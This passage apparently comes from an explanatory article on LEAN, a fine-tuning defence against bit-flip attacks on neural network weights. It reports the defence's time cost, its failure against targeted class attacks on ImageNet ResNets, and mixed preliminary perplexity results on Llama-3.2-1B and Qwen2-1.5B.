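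The fine-tuning takes about 1.5 times as long as usual. On one graphics card, it took 9 minutes for the small-image ResNet-18 and one to three hours for the ImageNet networks. It also requires training data, and the engineer has to compute the list again afterwards. LEAN did not help ImageNet ResNets against attacks that make the network mistake one chosen class for another, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the 1% code. The training reduces damage averaged over all classes, while these attacks use weights that matter mainly for one class.

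Results for language models are preliminary and mixed. Without a code, ten flips destroyed all three models that Rahaman and Bhunia tried, with or without LEAN. On Llama-3.2-1B with a 1% code, perplexity was worse with LEAN than with normal fine-tuning after ten flips (21 against 12.5) but better after 100 (61 against 210). On Qwen2-1.5B, LEAN raised the perplexity of the intact model from 11 to 13 and gave no benefit under attack.
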